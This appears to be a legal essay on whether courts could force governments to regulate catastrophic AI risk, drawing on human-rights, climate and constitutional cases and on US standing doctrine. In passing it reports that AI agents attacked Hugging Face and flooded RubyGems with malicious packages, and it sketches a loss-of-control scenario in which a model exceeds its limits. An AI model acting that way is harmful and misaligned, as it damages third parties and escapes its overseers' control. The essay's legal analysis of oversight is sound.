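*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a rubbish tip that endangered a whole slum neighbourhood in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts reported that nothing had been done to prevent a methane explosion there. The methane exploded in April 1993, and the waste buried several homes and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. The Court found a violation of Article 2. It held that the duty to protect life applies to any public or private activity that may endanger life, and especially to dangerous industrial activities. The state must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation,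 security and supervision of such activities, and must compel operators to take practical precautions.

The judges noted that a gas-extraction system would have reduced the danger without excessive cost. A plaintiff applying the case to frontier AI would have to persuade the Court that training or releasing a model is a dangerous activity, and identify a precaution as specific as the gas-extraction system. For example, a rule on isolating agents during cyber evaluations might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

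The European Court of Human Rights went further on uncertainty in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups and others had dumped, buried and burned waste in the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires, an area near Naples with 90 municipalities and about 2.9 million people. A parliamentary commission reported in 1996 that the authorities had known of the dumping since at least 1988 but had no plan to supervise or clean up the sites. In 1997 an informer described the systematic burial of hazardous waste to a second commission, but his statements remained a state secret until 2013.

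Several studies found higher cancer mortality in the area, but nobody could say exactly how the pollution had affected each applicant's health. According to the Court's official summary, this scientific uncertainty did not remove the state's duty to protect them. Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025) reports that the judges unanimously found a violation of the right to life under Article 2. Italy had asked them to decide the case only under Article 8, which protects private and family life. Heri's *Vindicating the ECtHR’s Role in Environmental Matters* (2025) identifies their focus on the right to life as a notable feature of the judgment.

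In *Cannavacciuolo*, Italy's defence listed soil surveys, cancer screening, patrols, drones and criminal trials, at least one of which had collapsed because the time limit for prosecution had expired. The Court found that these measures did not amount to a systematic and coordinated response. A government defending its record on AI would probably list institutes, voluntary tests and declarations, and the judgment gives a claimant good grounds to argue that such measures are not enough.

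The judgment is less helpful on how certain the danger itself must be. The Court still required a risk that was "sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent". Everyone agreed that the waste was present and toxic, but its effect on particular people was uncertain. With catastrophic AI, experts also disagree about whether the danger exists and how soon it could arise.

### What a regulatory framework must contain

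In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about climate change. The Court found a violation of Article 8 by 16 votes to one and did not decide whether Article 2 also applied. It gave states little discretion over whether to set climate targets but a wide choice of how to meet them. In judging whether a state has done enough, the Court considers whether it has:

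- set a date for carbon neutrality and a budget for the emissions that remain until then, or an equivalent way of quantifying them;
- set interim targets and pathways that could in principle meet the overall goal;
- provided evidence of whether it is meeting those targets;
- kept the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
- acted in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent way.

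Switzerland had no carbon budget, had missed an earlier target and had left gaps in its legislation. The last three requirements could easily apply to AI, since any government can monitor a risk, update its rules and act promptly. The first two depend on a quantity to limit. Without a unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, a court could find that a state had no framework for AI, but would struggle to say how strict that framework should be.

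The Supreme Court of the Netherlands had faced the same question of how much a state must do in *Urgenda* (2019). The Urgenda foundation wanted the Dutch state to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court ruled for the foundation under Articles 2 and 8. It held that a risk can be "real and immediate" without being close in time, as long as it directly threatens the people concerned, and that the state's duty can cover the population as a whole. It also rejected the excuse that other countries emitted more, because each state had to do its part.

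The judges took the 25% figure from a range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations scientific body, had given for developed countries and that states had repeatedly endorsed at climate conferences. The Dutch government had once accepted a higher target and could not explain why a lower one was still responsible. A claimant in an AI case could use the court's reasoning on immediacy and shared responsibility, but would have no comparable figure to rely on, because governments have not agreed on how much AI risk is acceptable.

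The United Kingdom is the most plausible European defendant because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and the country has no binding rules on frontier models. The government acknowledged the danger in the Bletchley Declaration, but its voluntary testing falls well short of the compulsory framework that *Öneryıldız* requires.

But the claimant would have trouble challenging a lack of legislation in British courts. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for public authorities to breach Convention rights, including by failing to act, but it exempts a failure to introduce a bill in Parliament or pass one. The claimant would probably have to go to Strasbourg instead, which could take a long time. The Swiss women got their judgment more than seven years after first asking their government to act.

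### National constitutions in Germany and South Korea

German courts have dealt with catastrophic technological risk since the 1970s. The government wanted to build a fast-breeder nuclear reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, at Kalkar. A nearby farmer challenged the construction permit, and an administrative court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act could constitutionally allow such a reactor.

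In its *Kalkar* decision of August 1978, Germany's Constitutional Court held that the law could allow nuclear reactors to be licensed without ruling out every danger to life. Requiring absolute certainty, the court reasoned, would ignore the limits of human knowledge and make it practically impossible to license any technology. Citizens therefore have to accept the residual risk that remains once an accident is practically impossible according to the best available science. The court left it to the legislature and the government to decide whether to use a new technology whose dangers are uncertain.

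A German government accused of neglecting AI risk would certainly cite *Kalkar*, but the court in that case tolerated a residual risk only because the Atomic Energy Act was so strict. The Act required operators to take every precaution that was necessary according to the latest science, and officials had to refuse the licence if a necessary precaution was not yet technically possible. The court also said that the legislature might have to reconsider its decision if new developments undermined the reasons for it. AI developers do not need a comparable licence to train a model, and some say openly that they cannot guarantee their safeguards. *Kalkar* therefore supports letting elected politicians decide how much risk is acceptable, but it does not justify their failure to decide.

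In *Neubauer* (2021), the Constitutional Court found part of Germany's climate law unconstitutional. Several young people had complained that the law set emissions targets only up to 2030. The court did not find that the state had breached its duty to protect life and health. It would find a breach only if the state had taken no protective measures, or if its measures were manifestly unsuitable, completely inadequate or fell far short of the goal of protection. Germany would very probably pass this test because it could point to the EU's AI Act.

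The claimants in *Neubauer* won because Germany's climate law threatened their future freedom. Germany could emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide, and the law allowed so much to be emitted before 2030 that everyone would face drastic restrictions afterwards. AI has no comparable fixed budget, so this part of the reasoning does not transfer well.

The more useful passage for an AI claimant concerns Article 20a of the German constitution, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The court held that when the science is uncertain, the legislature must take account of reliable indications of serious or irreversible damage. This duty is close to the precautionary principle, although it applies to the environment.

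South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in August 2024. The country's climate law required an emissions cut of at least 35% by 2030, which the government had raised to 40% by decree, and carbon neutrality by 2050, but set no targets for 2031 to 2049. The judges unanimously held that this gap breached the state's duty to give people at least minimal protection. They did not overturn the 2030 target. As in Germany, the legislature had already chosen a goal, and the court objected that the law left out the steps needed to reach it. Courts would find this reasoning harder to apply to a country that has adopted no goal on AI.

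### Brazil's action for unconstitutional omission

Some constitutions require the legislature to pass particular laws and let a court declare that it has failed to do so. Under Brazil's 1988 constitution, a limited group of officials and organizations, including the prosecutor general, can bring an action for unconstitutional omission before the Supremo Tribunal Federal, the country's highest court. They must identify a right that cannot take full effect without a statute and show that legislators have not passed one.

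One such action, ADO 73, concerns automation. Article 7 of Brazil's constitution gives workers "protection in the face of automation, in the form of the law", but more than 30 years later Congress had not passed that law. The prosecutor general cited a 2017 study's estimate that automation and AI could eliminate up to half of Brazilian jobs. He also argued that the state must protect fundamental rights sufficiently, much the same idea that South Korea's judges applied.

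Both houses of Congress replied that they could not be in default because members had introduced many bills on the subject, some still pending. The attorney general argued that the court could not set Congress a deadline without violating the separation of powers. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* (2025) rejected these arguments. On 9 October 2025 the judges unanimously found an unconstitutional omission and gave Congress 24 months to end it. They accepted that the clause might look obsolete, given the speed of technological change, but held that it still bound legislators until it was repealed.

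The deadline may not be strictly binding. When the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2024) gave Congress 18 months to regulate extra pay for arduous work, it said this was a reasonable timeframe, not a time limit imposed on Congress.

ADO 73 is a rare case in which a country's highest court has declared unlawful a legislature's failure to legislate on a danger from technology, but it would be a weak precedent for limits on frontier AI. The judges said that protecting workers cannot mean restricting technological progress, and they suggested training and social insurance instead. The case also depended on a clause that mentions automation.

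Article 225 of Brazil's constitution is closer to catastrophic risk. It requires the government to control techniques, methods and substances that endanger life, the quality of life or the environment. A claimant could argue that a frontier model is such a technique. But the clause is in a chapter on the environment and does not expressly call for a new statute, so the omission would be harder to prove.

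### The argument that states must regulate extinction risk

Constitutions bind only their own countries, but Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges every state to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The best-known version of that principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment.

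One argument is that states must regulate AI companies because many experts believe that AI could end human life, even though they disagree about how likely this is. On this argument, precaution has become a general principle of international law, no longer limited to the environment, and it requires states to act on such threats. The right to life requires the same, because a right that protected people only from certain and imminent dangers would often protect them too late. The duty to regulate falls on states because human-rights treaties do not bind companies directly. A court could accept some of these steps and reject others, so each needs separate testing.

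Druzin and colleagues warn that people may lose control of an AI system more intelligent than they are, and that it may pursue goals that conflict with theirs. They concede that scientists disagree about whether this threat exists at all, which makes it less certain than a threat whose likelihood alone is disputed. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has required "plausible indications of potential risks". OpenAI's Astra designation and the Hugging Face attack probably meet that standard for a severe cyberattack, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, which is the catastrophe the argument concerns.

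EU law offers the best support for treating precaution as a general principle, because the EU's General Court has extended it from the environment to health and consumer safety. Its global status is less clear, since World Trade Organization panels have declined to decide whether it is a general rule of international law, and some scholars would confine it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite this contrary material in their footnotes, but their conclusion that precaution is a general principle reads as more settled than those sources allow.

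Many authorities use the precautionary principle to defend a government that has chosen to regulate. The EU's courts, for example, have upheld restrictions on products whose dangers scientists had not yet proved. A plaintiff suing over inaction needs a stronger version of the principle, one that compels a government to regulate. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea moved in that direction in 2011, when it said that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions as part of their duty of due diligence, which requires a proper effort to prevent harm but not success in every case.

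The article goes further and suggests that developers should have to prove their models safe before release. But in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a paper factory, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

Opponents of AI regulation also object to the precautionary principle itself. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are uncertain. Cass Sunstein, another American law professor, has criticized strong versions of the principle because regulating and failing to regulate can both cause harm, so such versions would forbid both. This objection has force here. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to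 life, for instance by containing disease outbreaks, and a government could argue that slowing AI would cost lives.

Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein himself accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate, provided regulators choose the cheapest effective measures. This is a good reply to people who oppose any regulation, but it supports inexpensive rules, such as mandatory incident reports, more clearly than a halt to development.

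The most helpful text for the argument that states must act on catastrophic AI risks is *General Comment No. 36*, in which the Human Rights Committee interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 parties. The Committee is a body of experts whose interpretations carry weight but do not bind states. It wrote that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, even if nobody dies. It endorsed a precautionary approach only for the environment, climate change and unsustainable development.

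Some of the decisions in the article support its argument less than they first appear to. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Committee considered the threat that rising seas would make islands in the Torres Strait uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The islanders won on other rights but lost on the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government could make the same argument about AI. The article also presents European cases on a waste tip and a reservoir as examples of threats that had not yet materialized, but the waste tip, in Istanbul, had exploded, and the people living below the reservoir sued after a flood.

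Its footnotes cite a decision that supports the opposite conclusion, on a technology whose dangers are closer to AI's. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to hear their objections to its new operating licence. The European Court of Human Rights decided that the Convention did not entitle them to a hearing, because they had not shown that the station exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger. The case concerned access to a court, not the right to life, and *Cannavacciuolo* is more recent and more favourable to applicants. Even so, the Court has treated claims about uncertain dangers more favourably once harm has begun.

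According to Druzin and colleagues, the state must set up laws and institutions that deter threats to life, but has some discretion over how. They leave the form of AI regulation to later research. Until that is settled, a court cannot tell whether the EU AI Act or a US state law such as SB 53 satisfies the duty. A total absence of binding rules would be the easiest breach to prove, but even the United States can point to state legislation.

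The Covenant is also hardest to enforce in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. The United States ratified it but declared that American courts cannot apply its main rights directly, and has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

### Due diligence after the 2025 climate opinion

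On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' climate change obligations. The opinion is not binding, but national judges are likely to treat it as an authoritative statement of international law. The court held that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, requires them to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and it described the standard for climate change as stringent. A state can break international law by failing to regulate private companies that emit greenhouse gases.

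The opinion also specifies what due diligence requires. States must obtain scientific information, assess risks, adopt suitable rules and make sure that companies follow them. They must also notify and consult other states where necessary. The court expects more of countries with greater resources, and a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. The court used precaution to interpret due diligence but did not announce a separate duty to regulate every uncertain risk.

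This approach would suit AI quite well, because a judge would not have to decide how likely a catastrophe is before asking whether a government had assessed the danger and supervised developers. But the court was discussing the environment. It set out a broader rule in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

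A 2001 text by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, covers hazardous activities that may harm other countries. Its definition of risk includes a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which would make disputes about the exact likelihood of an AI catastrophe less important. But the text covers only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, and lawyers would argue over whether a cyberattack qualifies. It is also not a treaty, and its duties are owed by states to other states, so another government could invoke them more easily than a citizen could.

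### How far the climate cases apply to AI

Most of the victories above came in climate cases, and AI plaintiffs will rely on them heavily. But catastrophic AI risk differs from climate change on several points that mattered to the judges.

| Point | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | Very strong on causes and main effects | Weak on likelihood and timing; stronger on some cyber capabilities |
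| Measurable targets | Emissions and temperature | Computing power, a poor measure of danger |
| Treaty commitments | Worldwide treaties with shared goals | No worldwide treaty; a European-led convention with general duties |
| Causation | Every country contributes a share | A few developers in a few countries, but no catastrophe to trace |
| Identifiable victims | People already suffering from heat, floods and rising seas | Possibly everyone, and nobody in particular so far |

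Scientific agreement let judges in the climate cases avoid choosing between experts. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so a government can hardly dispute those summaries in court. The International AI Safety Report is much newer, and governments that take part do not have to accept its findings. A court could rely on it for evidence of what models can already do, but would find less agreement on whether models could cause human extinction.

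The lack of a measurable target is probably the greater obstacle. In *Urgenda*, the judges could use emissions figures to tell whether the state had complied. Computing thresholds can't serve the same purpose because, as Governor Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047, they measure a model's size and not its danger. A claimant could instead seek a duty that doesn't depend on a number, such as independent testing of models before release. But governments have not agreed on a standard for those tests, so the judge would be relying on general principles of safety regulation.

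Treaties helped climate claimants show that their governments had already accepted a goal. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address existential risk. However, under the convention each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights. A state that joined the convention and never made this assessment would have failed to take a specific step the convention requires, although the assessment could conclude that no ban was necessary.

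AI plaintiffs in some countries have an advantage over climate plaintiffs on causation. The Netherlands produces a tiny share of the world's emissions, so its courts had to explain why a national cut would matter. The United States has authority over most of the leading developers, so American rules would affect the risk directly. A country with no frontier developer has much less influence, though it can regulate the use of models within its borders. Its citizens probably cannot use the European Convention against the country where a model was built. In *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the Strasbourg court refused to let young people in Portugal sue the other governments over the effects of those countries' emissions on them.

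The last difference is who is at risk. The older Swiss women could show that heatwaves are more likely to kill people their age, but that did not give them victim status as individuals, and only their association could sue. The residents near Naples could point to the waste around their homes. Someone who fears extinction from AI can point only to a risk that everyone shares. A patient who depends on a hospital that hackers have already attacked would have a more personal claim about AI's cyber capabilities, but the danger would be much smaller.

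## Who may sue over a risk shared by everyone

A plaintiff who can point to a legal duty also needs standing. In US federal courts, this requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits judges to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies". A person who shares a danger with everyone else still needs a personal stake. The plaintiff must prove an injury, show that the defendant caused or will cause it (causation), and show that a court order would probably prevent or repair it (redressability). State courts can set looser rules, as California's do.

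All three parts are difficult in a case about catastrophic AI risk. The catastrophe has not happened, private companies would cause it, and a developer abroad could cause it no matter what an American judge ordered.

### An injury that lies in the future

The injury must be concrete and personal, and it must have happened or be imminent. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to consult the Interior Department about projects that might harm endangered animals, but the department had decided that this requirement did not apply to projects abroad. Two members of a conservation group had visited affected areas in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back, though they had set no dates. The Court held that these "some day" intentions did not make their injury imminent.

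The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue over a violation, but the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must still show a concrete and imminent injury. Even if Congress let anyone enforce a future AI statute, a citizen who was merely worried about the risk could not sue in federal court.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, human rights groups and media organizations challenged a law on the surveillance of foreigners abroad because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people overseas. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" to give standing. It listed five things that would have to happen before the plaintiffs were harmed, including officials targeting their contacts and a special court approving the surveillance procedures. The plaintiffs also pointed to the cost of precautions,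 such as travelling to talk in person, but the Court said that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

A claim about loss of control over AI depends on a similar chain of events: a developer trains a sufficiently capable model, tests miss the danger, the model exceeds its limits, other safeguards fail, and the damage reaches the plaintiff. The attack on Hugging Face makes some of these events less speculative, but not the last steps.

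In a footnote to *Clapper*, the Supreme Court conceded that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of requiring that harm be certainly impending. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), it presented the two as alternatives. AI plaintiffs would rely on substantial risk, but the Court has never said how large the risk has to be.

In another *Clapper* footnote, the Court rejected a suggestion made at the hearing that officials could tell the judge privately whether they were intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. The Court's reason was that plaintiffs have to prove their own standing. So a plaintiff probably could not use the question of standing to make officials reveal any alarming results from the government's confidential tests of frontier models.

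### The arithmetic of a small risk

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit found a very small risk sufficient for standing to sue. The EPA had allowed continued production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet radiation. The Council, an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed too much production.

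The judges first dismissed the case because they found the annual risk trivial, calculating that the rule would take about 12,000 years to kill one NRDC member. The EPA's own expert then told them that annual figures were impractical and that they should use the lifetime risk, so they changed their minds.

The EPA's expert put each person's lifetime risk of getting a nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 129,000, and an industry group's expert put it at 1 in 200,000. NRDC had nearly 500,000 members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the rule, and held that this was enough for standing. They expressed no opinion on whether courts should use a numerical test. NRDC still lost the case because the international decisions it relied on were not enforceable law.

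The same calculation for AI requires an estimate of the risk. One candidate is the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, a 5% chance of extinction. Another is Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", if that means everyone dies, which is more than he said. A court would consider only the part of the risk that the government's conduct adds, so the table uses one hundredth of the total as the part that a missing safety rule would have removed. That fraction is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

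| Estimate | Added risk to each person | Expected victims among 500,000 members | Chance of at least one victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, industry's expert | 1 in 200,000 | 2.5 | about 92% |
| Methyl bromide, EPA's expert | 1 in 129,000 | 3.9 | about 98% |
| AI extinction, survey median of 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 250 | 0.05% |
| AI disaster, Amodei's 25% | 1 in 400 | 1,250 | 0.25% |

An AI group would have a far stronger claim than NRDC if judged by the expected number of victims, but the last column suggests it would have a weaker one if judged by the chance that at least one member is harmed. Skin cancers mostly occur independently, so at least one person in a group of half a million is very likely to get one. Extinction would kill every member or none, so a group of half a million is no more likely to suffer a loss than a group of one. The D.C. Circuit generally requires a "substantial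 probability" of injury, and 0.05% does not seem to meet that standard.

The plaintiff could answer that the severity of the harm should count. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff has to show. Sand's *Standing Uncertainty* argues that courts should interpret "substantial risk" in terms of expected value, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For a world population of eight billion, a 1-in-2,000 chance of extinction means four million expected deaths. But standing depends on the plaintiff's own injury, so a court would probably consider only the plaintiff's 1-in-2,000 chance of dying. That is still much worse than the risk the judges accepted from methyl bromide.

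Giving so much weight to severity is a problem because anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to offset its low probability. The D.C. Circuit has warned that plaintiffs could present any hypothetical injury as an increased risk. To guard against this, a court has to ask where the probability estimate came from.

### Measured risks and stated beliefs

Both sides in the methyl bromide case used the same quantitative model, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.6. Scientists had studied how the pesticide depletes the ozone layer, how that depletion increases ultraviolet radiation, and how the radiation causes skin cancer.

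Amodei's 25% estimate is not based on a comparable model. It is his personal degree of belief, and an equally qualified expert could say 1% without making an identifiable mistake. There are no past AI catastrophes to check either number against. A judge could reasonably treat the estimate as the kind of fear that failed to establish standing in *Clapper*, even though it is stated as a percentage.

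The evidence a plaintiff needs depends on the stage of the case. When a defendant first asks a trial judge to dismiss a claim, the judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so a chief executive's published estimate of the risk might be enough. Later the plaintiff needs evidence of specific facts. Many challenges to agency rules start in an appeals court, where the plaintiff needs that evidence from the outset.

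Plaintiffs can lack standing even when the danger is well documented. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, argued that a federal standard for tyre-pressure warnings in cars was too weak and left its members at greater risk. The D.C. Circuit asked the group for more evidence of standing in 2007 and dismissed its challenge the following year because that evidence was inadequate. A plaintiff suing over catastrophic AI risk would have far less data than there is on car accidents, which happen every day and which governments count carefully.

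The Supreme Court has also made NRDC's method less secure. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Sierra Club relied partly on the likelihood that some of its 700,000 members would visit forests affected by timber sales. The Court required the group to name a member who would suffer harm. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, Professor Mank argues that *Summers* is hard to reconcile with an earlier case in which people had standing because they reasonably avoided a polluted river. A group suing over AI risk could easily name a member, since extinction would threaten all of them, but it would still have to prove that the danger was imminent.

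A plaintiff would therefore do better to sue over a narrower risk with documented incidents, though the case would then no longer be about extinction. Break-ins by AI agents, for example, have happened, and investigators can count them and examine their causes.

### Shared injuries and generalized grievances

Sharing a risk with many others does not by itself prevent someone from suing. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the EPA's argument that the harm from greenhouse gases was too widespread for anyone to have standing. The sea had risen by 10 to 20 centimetres over the twentieth century and was already taking coastal land, much of which belonged to Massachusetts. The state could sue over its loss even though other landowners had the same problem. The Court relied on *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), in which it had allowed voters to sue for information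 about political spending that every other voter lacked too.

Federal courts reject generalized grievances, in which someone complains that the government is breaking the law but has no other stake in the matter. Suppose Congress ordered the Commerce Department to write AI safety rules and the department has not done so. A man who complains only about that failure has a generalized grievance. If he can show that, without the rules, a cyberattack will probably shut down the hospital where he has dialysis three times a week, he has a personal injury, even if thousands of other patients have the same one.

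Death in an AI catastrophe would be as concrete as any injury, so sharing the risk with everyone else should not defeat a plaintiff who can prove that the danger is likely and near. Judges do not always reason this way. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii counted it against the plaintiff that AI's risks would not affect him differently from other residents.

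### Causation and redress

Causation is usually harder to prove when a plaintiff complains that the government has regulated someone else too lightly. The most recent major example is the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The FDA had relaxed its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. Doctors who opposed abortion and did not prescribe the drug argued that more women would suffer complications and need these doctors to treat them.

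The justices unanimously held that the doctors lacked standing. A plaintiff must show that other people will probably react to the government's conduct in predictable ways, and that their reaction will probably cause the plaintiff's injury. The Court feared that a looser rule would let an emergency doctor challenge a higher speed limit, or a firefighter challenge a relaxed building code. A cybersecurity consultant or hospital doctor who expects extra work after an AI attack would lack standing for the same reason.

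Someone whom the attack would injure directly has a better argument, but would have to show that a rule would have changed what developers did and that the change would have prevented the injury. Large companies usually obey rules that carry heavy fines, so their reaction is fairly predictable. Whether the change would have prevented the injury depends on the rule. A requirement to isolate agents during cyber evaluations is closely connected to the attack on Hugging Face, but a requirement to publish a safety plan is not.

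Redressability is a problem when developers abroad contribute to the same risk. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the EPA argued that rules for American cars would be pointless because emissions from China and India were likely to grow. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and held that a remedy only has to slow or reduce the harm. Because Congress had also given people a specific right to challenge the EPA's refusal, Massachusetts needed to show only some possibility that a ruling would make the agency reconsider.

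If an agency denied a group's petition for AI rules, the group could claim a similar right under the Administrative Procedure Act. But that right would help only a plaintiff who also had a concrete interest to protect. Redressability would still be easier to show in a suit asking the agency to reconsider one denial than in a suit asking for a national plan, which the young plaintiffs in *Juliana* sought when they lost on that ground.

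American rules would cover most of the leading developers, but partial control may help less with AI than with the climate. Every tonne of greenhouse gas avoided reduces the total that accumulates, whereas a single dangerous model might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, and American rules would not stop a Chinese developer from training it. The plaintiff would have to show that the rules would lower the overall probability of catastrophe. The rules probably would lower it while American developers are ahead, unless they helped less careful competitors overtake those developers.

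In *Alliance*, the Supreme Court also refused to grant standing just because nobody else might be able to sue. It noted that standing rules make courts decide some questions later, which gives the political process time to resolve them. This delay is usually reasonable, since the first people harmed can sue. It is much harder to defend when the risk is extinction, which would leave no one to sue. Courts have not made an exception for such dangers. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) found that no lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider had produced a ruling on the danger itself, because of jurisdictional obstacles.

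### Europe, India and the Philippines

The European Court of Human Rights also turns away people who sue only on the public's behalf. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it held that an individual has victim status in a climate case only if climate change affects that person especially intensely and there is a pressing need to protect them individually. The four Swiss women who applied as individuals did not qualify.

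Associations face an easier test. They must be lawfully established in the country, exist to defend people's human rights against climate change, and be genuinely able to represent those affected, but they do not have to show that any member would qualify as a victim. The Swiss association, which had more than 2,000 members, met these conditions. An American court would have required at least one member to have standing individually.

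An association against catastrophic AI risk could adopt similar statutes, but the Court might not treat it the same way. The Court justified its approach by the particular features of climate change, including the burden on future generations. In *Cannavacciuolo*, it declined to extend the approach to associations complaining about toxic waste near Naples. It may well decide that AI risk, like waste dumping, is too different from climate change.

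Indian courts are much more open. In *S.P. Gupta v. Union of India* (1981), the Supreme Court held that any member of the public acting in good faith can sue over a public wrong, or on behalf of people too poor or disadvantaged to sue for themselves. Judges have even accepted letters as petitions, although they can reject busybodies and people with private motives. In 2023 the lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla filed a public interest case asking the Delhi High Court to make the government regulate AI and deepfakes, and the government formed a committee on deepfakes while the case was pending.

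The Philippine Supreme Court went further in *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), letting a group of children sue to have logging licences cancelled on behalf of their own generation and generations not yet born. That reasoning suits a danger that could prevent later generations from existing. But the children relied on a constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology, and someone suing over AI would have to connect the danger to that right or find another one.

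In both countries, a concerned citizen would have a good chance of getting a hearing but would be unlikely to affect how a company in California trains its models.

### The plaintiff with the best claim

In an American federal court, a company that AI agents have already hacked has the strongest claim to have been injured. Hugging Face could point to a break-in that OpenAI's own report traces to OpenAI's agents, so it would not have to predict a first attack. The Supreme Court has also recognized that lax regulation of one business can injure others that deal with it.

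But past harm is not enough to obtain an order about the future. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages, but not an order against chokeholds unless he showed that the police were likely to choke him again. A hacked company would need evidence that another attack was likely. It could cite the flood of malicious packages that OpenAI's agents sent to RubyGems two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Its case would also be narrow, because plaintiffs need standing for each kind of order they request. A company injured by a break-in could ask for rules on isolating agents, but not on biological weapons. It might not want to sue at all if AI developers are among its customers.

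A state could bring a broader case. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" when deciding whether it could sue, partly because states give up powers when they join the Union. Massachusetts could not negotiate an emissions treaty with China, and federal law might override its own limits on car emissions. The argument would fit AI especially well if Congress prevented states from regulating frontier models and then set no limits itself. A state also owns hospitals, universities and computer networks that an AI cyberattack could damage.

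The state would still need evidence about those systems comparable to Massachusetts's evidence that its coastline was shrinking. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that the majority had invented a new doctrine for states, and the current Court may be less willing to grant them standing. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it denied two states standing to challenge federal immigration enforcement priorities and warned that indirect costs to a state can be too remote from a federal policy.

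To sue, an association has to rely on its members' injuries or prove one of its own. In *Alliance*, the medical groups argued that the FDA had forced them to spend money on studies, petitions and public education. The Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". An AI safety nonprofit that tests models and petitions agencies would lose if it made the same argument. A nonprofit that ran a software registry would have a much better case if AI agents disrupted its service. Justice Clarence Thomas would reconsider whether associations can ever sue over their members' injuries, but no other justice joined his opinion.

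An ordinary resident has the weakest claim. A dialysis patient whose hospital has already suffered an AI-assisted attack might succeed if they could show that another attack was likely and that a particular rule would help prevent it.

The most practical solution is for several of these plaintiffs to sue together. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that only one petitioner needs standing for a court to consider a shared petition. A state with a damaged hospital network could show the injury needed for standing, and a safety group that could not sue alone could provide the technical evidence.

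## Separation of powers: arguments for and against court intervention

A plaintiff who has standing can still lose because the judges think elected officials should resolve the dispute. In the United States, federal courts refuse to decide some disputes for this reason under the political question doctrine. The doctrine seldom ends a case by itself, but the same reasoning affects courts' decisions on standing and remedies.

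### The six factors in Baker v. Carr

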